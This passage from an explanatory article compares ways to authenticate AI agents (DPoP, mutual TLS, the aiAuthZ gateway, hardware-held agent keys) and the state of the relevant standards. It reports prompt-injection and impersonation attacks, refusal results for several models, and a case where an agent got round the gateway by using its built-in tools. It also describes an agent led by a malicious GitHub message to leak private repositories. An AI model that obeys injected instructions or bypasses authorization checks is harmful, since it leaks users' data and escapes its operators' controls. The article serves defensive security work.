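Without the key, the example is a bearer token, and anyone who steals a copy can use it for up to 15 minutes. Many agent credentials last far longer. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless by itself. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works in these steps:

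1. The client generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each request, the client signs a short statement that contains the method, the server's address, the time and a random identifier.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token. It rejects a statement that is too old or has a different address, and it can remember the identifiers to prevent reuse.

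The address in the statement also helps against a fake server. If the agent connects to attacker.example by mistake, the attacker can't reuse the agent's signed statement at calendar.example.

The other common method is mutual TLS, which uses the encryption behind HTTPS. Both the client and the server present certificates, and the client proves that it holds the private key matching its own. The token contains the fingerprint of the client's certificate.

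Mutual TLS is awkward behind a reverse proxy because the proxy has to forward the client's certificate details to the server, often in a header that other programs might forge. A DPoP statement passes through the proxy with the request, so the server can check it directly. But the server needs the public address that the client signed, as with Twilio's signatures behind a tunnel. A hostile proxy could still change the request body, which the statement doesn't cover.

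MCP's core specification uses bearer tokens, and Ganesan describes DPoP as an extension, so a client may not support it. Neither method stops malware that can copy the private key or get the client to sign a request.

### aiAuthZ: checking requests on another machine

A service can verify an agent's token and key without knowing which person prompted the request. This matters when several people can message the same agent. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway for this situation. It runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for changing its rules:

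1. A user sends a message with a signature, made with a secret key that the user shares with the gateway. The signature covers the user's ID, the session, the text, the time and a nonce.
2. The gateway checks the signature, and rejects the message if it is more than five minutes old or repeats a nonce.
3. It records that user as the active user of the session. Nobody else can send messages in the same session.
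4. When the agent wants to use a tool, it has to cite the latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent it.
5. The gateway checks whether that user's role permits the tool, then checks the tool's settings, such as the recipient of a payment, and finally how often the session's workspace has used the tool.

The researcher who renamed themselves "Chris" to deceive the agent Ash would have failed at the second step because they didn't have Chris's key. But ordinary chat apps don't sign messages this way, so users would need extra software.

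Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on the study by Shapira and colleagues. Each model faced every attack five times, and a single dangerous tool call counted as a failure. Among the 14 models that completed all the scenarios, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, and Kimi K2.5, the model Ash ran on, each refused only four.

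With the gateway in place, no dangerous call succeeded. The setup almost guaranteed this result, because the gateway treated the attacker as a non-owner and its rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners. A more informative test compared parts of the design on nine cases from the same study. The full design stopped all nine. Rules about tools and their settings stopped four when applied without the caller's identity, and delegation tokens without such rules stopped none. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs for this test, so it compares the ideas rather than the actual products.

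In a banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients and stopped seven tool calls that would have helped an attacker. It also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks that the two models completed fell from 100 to 80 percent. No attack succeeded with or without the gateway, so in this test it reduced usefulness without a measured gain in security. User identity did not affect the result, because the hidden instruction arrived while the agent was working for the real user.

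Each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. This presumably excludes the network trip to the separate machine, which would normally take longer.

The easiest way to bypass aiAuthZ is to use a tool that doesn't go through it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Operators therefore have to turn such tools off or block all of the agent's network connections except the one to the gateway. They can also keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it.

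### Agent Authenticator: keys in hardware

Ganesan's November 2026 proposal, Agent Authenticator, protects the agent's credentials instead of the user's messages. It adapts the passkey, a key pair that people use to log in without a password. The private key usually stays in secure hardware, and the browser allows its use only on the website it was created for. An unattended agent can't use an ordinary passkey because each login requires a person to act.

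In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware:

1. The authenticator creates a different key for each service.
2. The owner uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval.
3. When the agent contacts a service, the software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the encrypted connection. The model can't choose the address that goes into the signature.
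4. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate. For a listed risky action, it sends the details to the owner's phone and waits for approval.
5. It signs the request, and the service issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The third step would have helped against the OpenClaw flaw that let the model choose a gateway address, to which OpenClaw then sent its token. An attacker's server would have received nothing useful, because the agent has no key for that address.

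Nobody has built a complete version, so there are no measurements of its speed or security. Ganesan examines five real incidents and thinks the design would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two. In one incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Hardware-held keys would have left much less to copy, but developers who also kept passwords and tokens on disk could still have lost those.

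The authenticator is meant to sign only for programs it started, but like a gateway on a Unix socket, it can't easily tell which program is asking. Malware that passed this check could get signatures for any action that doesn't need approval on the phone.

| | aiAuthZ | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it identifies | The user who sent the latest message | The agent, and the person who signed its mandate |
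| Where it keeps the secret | With the user and on a separate gateway | In secure hardware |
| Evidence | A working version with tests | A design and an informal analysis |
| Main way around it | Tools that don't go through the gateway | Malware that gets the authenticator to sign |

The designs could work together, since knowing who sent a message and protecting the agent's own keys are separate problems.

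### Where the standards stand

Most of the techniques in these designs are already standards, but there is no finished standard for combining them in AI agents. Documents with similar names can have very different status:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange, DPoP, mutual TLS for OAuth | Published IETF standards | Delegation, and tokens tied to keys |
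| Shared Signals | Final OpenID Foundation specification (2025) | Warnings between services that an account has lost access |
| MCP authorization | Published by the MCP project, optional | Login and token rules for tool servers |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF draft | The version of OAuth that MCP's rules use |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF draft, already in use at some companies | An employer's control over which applications an agent may reach |
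| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | IETF draft | A way of combining existing standards for agents |
| NIST's agent identity project | Concept paper and planned demonstration | No finished guidance yet |

AIMS is the broadest of the IETF drafts. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), which applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing a protocol. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the draft calls fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and mandates stronger credentials. But a draft can't oblige anyone to use them, and this one is intended only as an informational document.

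SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?* also describes AIMS as the work of individuals, but by November Ganesan listed it under the name of an IETF working group. When a working group adopts a draft, its members agree to develop it, but the draft can still change or fail. Other drafts lapse, and *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a proposal for agent identities, has an expiry date of September 1.

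Besides finishing its work on Shared Signals, the OpenID Foundation has proposed ways for agents to act on a user's behalf. Otsuka and colleagues doubt these proposals will work for busy agents, because they rely on asking a person for consent, and agents can make requests much faster than a person can answer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It invited comments until April 2 on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate the technology. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments, and NIST plans to add more material as it becomes ready. NIST's agent identity standard doesn't exist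 yet, so no product can comply with it, even if it is advertised as compliant.

### When the right agent has the wrong instructions

In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious message in a public GitHub project could make an agent read its user's private projects and publish their contents. Neither an audience check nor proof of possession would have stopped the attack, because the user had authorized the agent and it used a valid token at the right service.

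Both proposals have this limit. aiAuthZ can verify that Alice sent the latest message, but not whether the agent's next action comes from her message or from a web page it read afterwards. Agent Authenticator signs any request within the mandate, whatever prompted it. Kodathala also found that whether a model refuses a hostile instruction can depend on where the instruction appears. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to leak data when it appeared in a short text, but followed the same instruction in the middle of a long log.

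Narrow token scopes limit what a deceived agent can do. In the GitHub case, the token covered every project the user could open. If it had covered only the public project, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. Separating permission to read private data from permission to publish also helps, because an agent with both can leak data through two calls that are each permitted.

MCP lets a client start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call. The client is supposed to include its earlier scopes in each new request, so an agent that needed to delete one file in the morning may still be able to delete files in the afternoon. If the refusal doesn't specify the scopes needed, the client may also request every scope the server lists. Operators can avoid much of this by naming the exact scopes in each refusal and giving risky operations their own short-lived tokens.

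Asking the user to confirm an action is useful where a scope would be too broad or too strict. In the banking test, the gateway could have asked the user about the first payment to a new recipient instead of refusing it. The approval has to cover the exact recipient and amount, and the user should see both as they appear in the request. If the user saw only the agent's summary, a deceived agent could describe a payment to the landlord while sending the money elsewhere.

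People also stop reading prompts that appear too often, a risk Ganesan acknowledges. Confirmation therefore suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying someone new, deleting a project or publishing a software package. Even then, the user may approve a false invoice because they, like the agent, believe it is real. For a payment to a new account, calling the supplier on a known number is a better check than another prompt.
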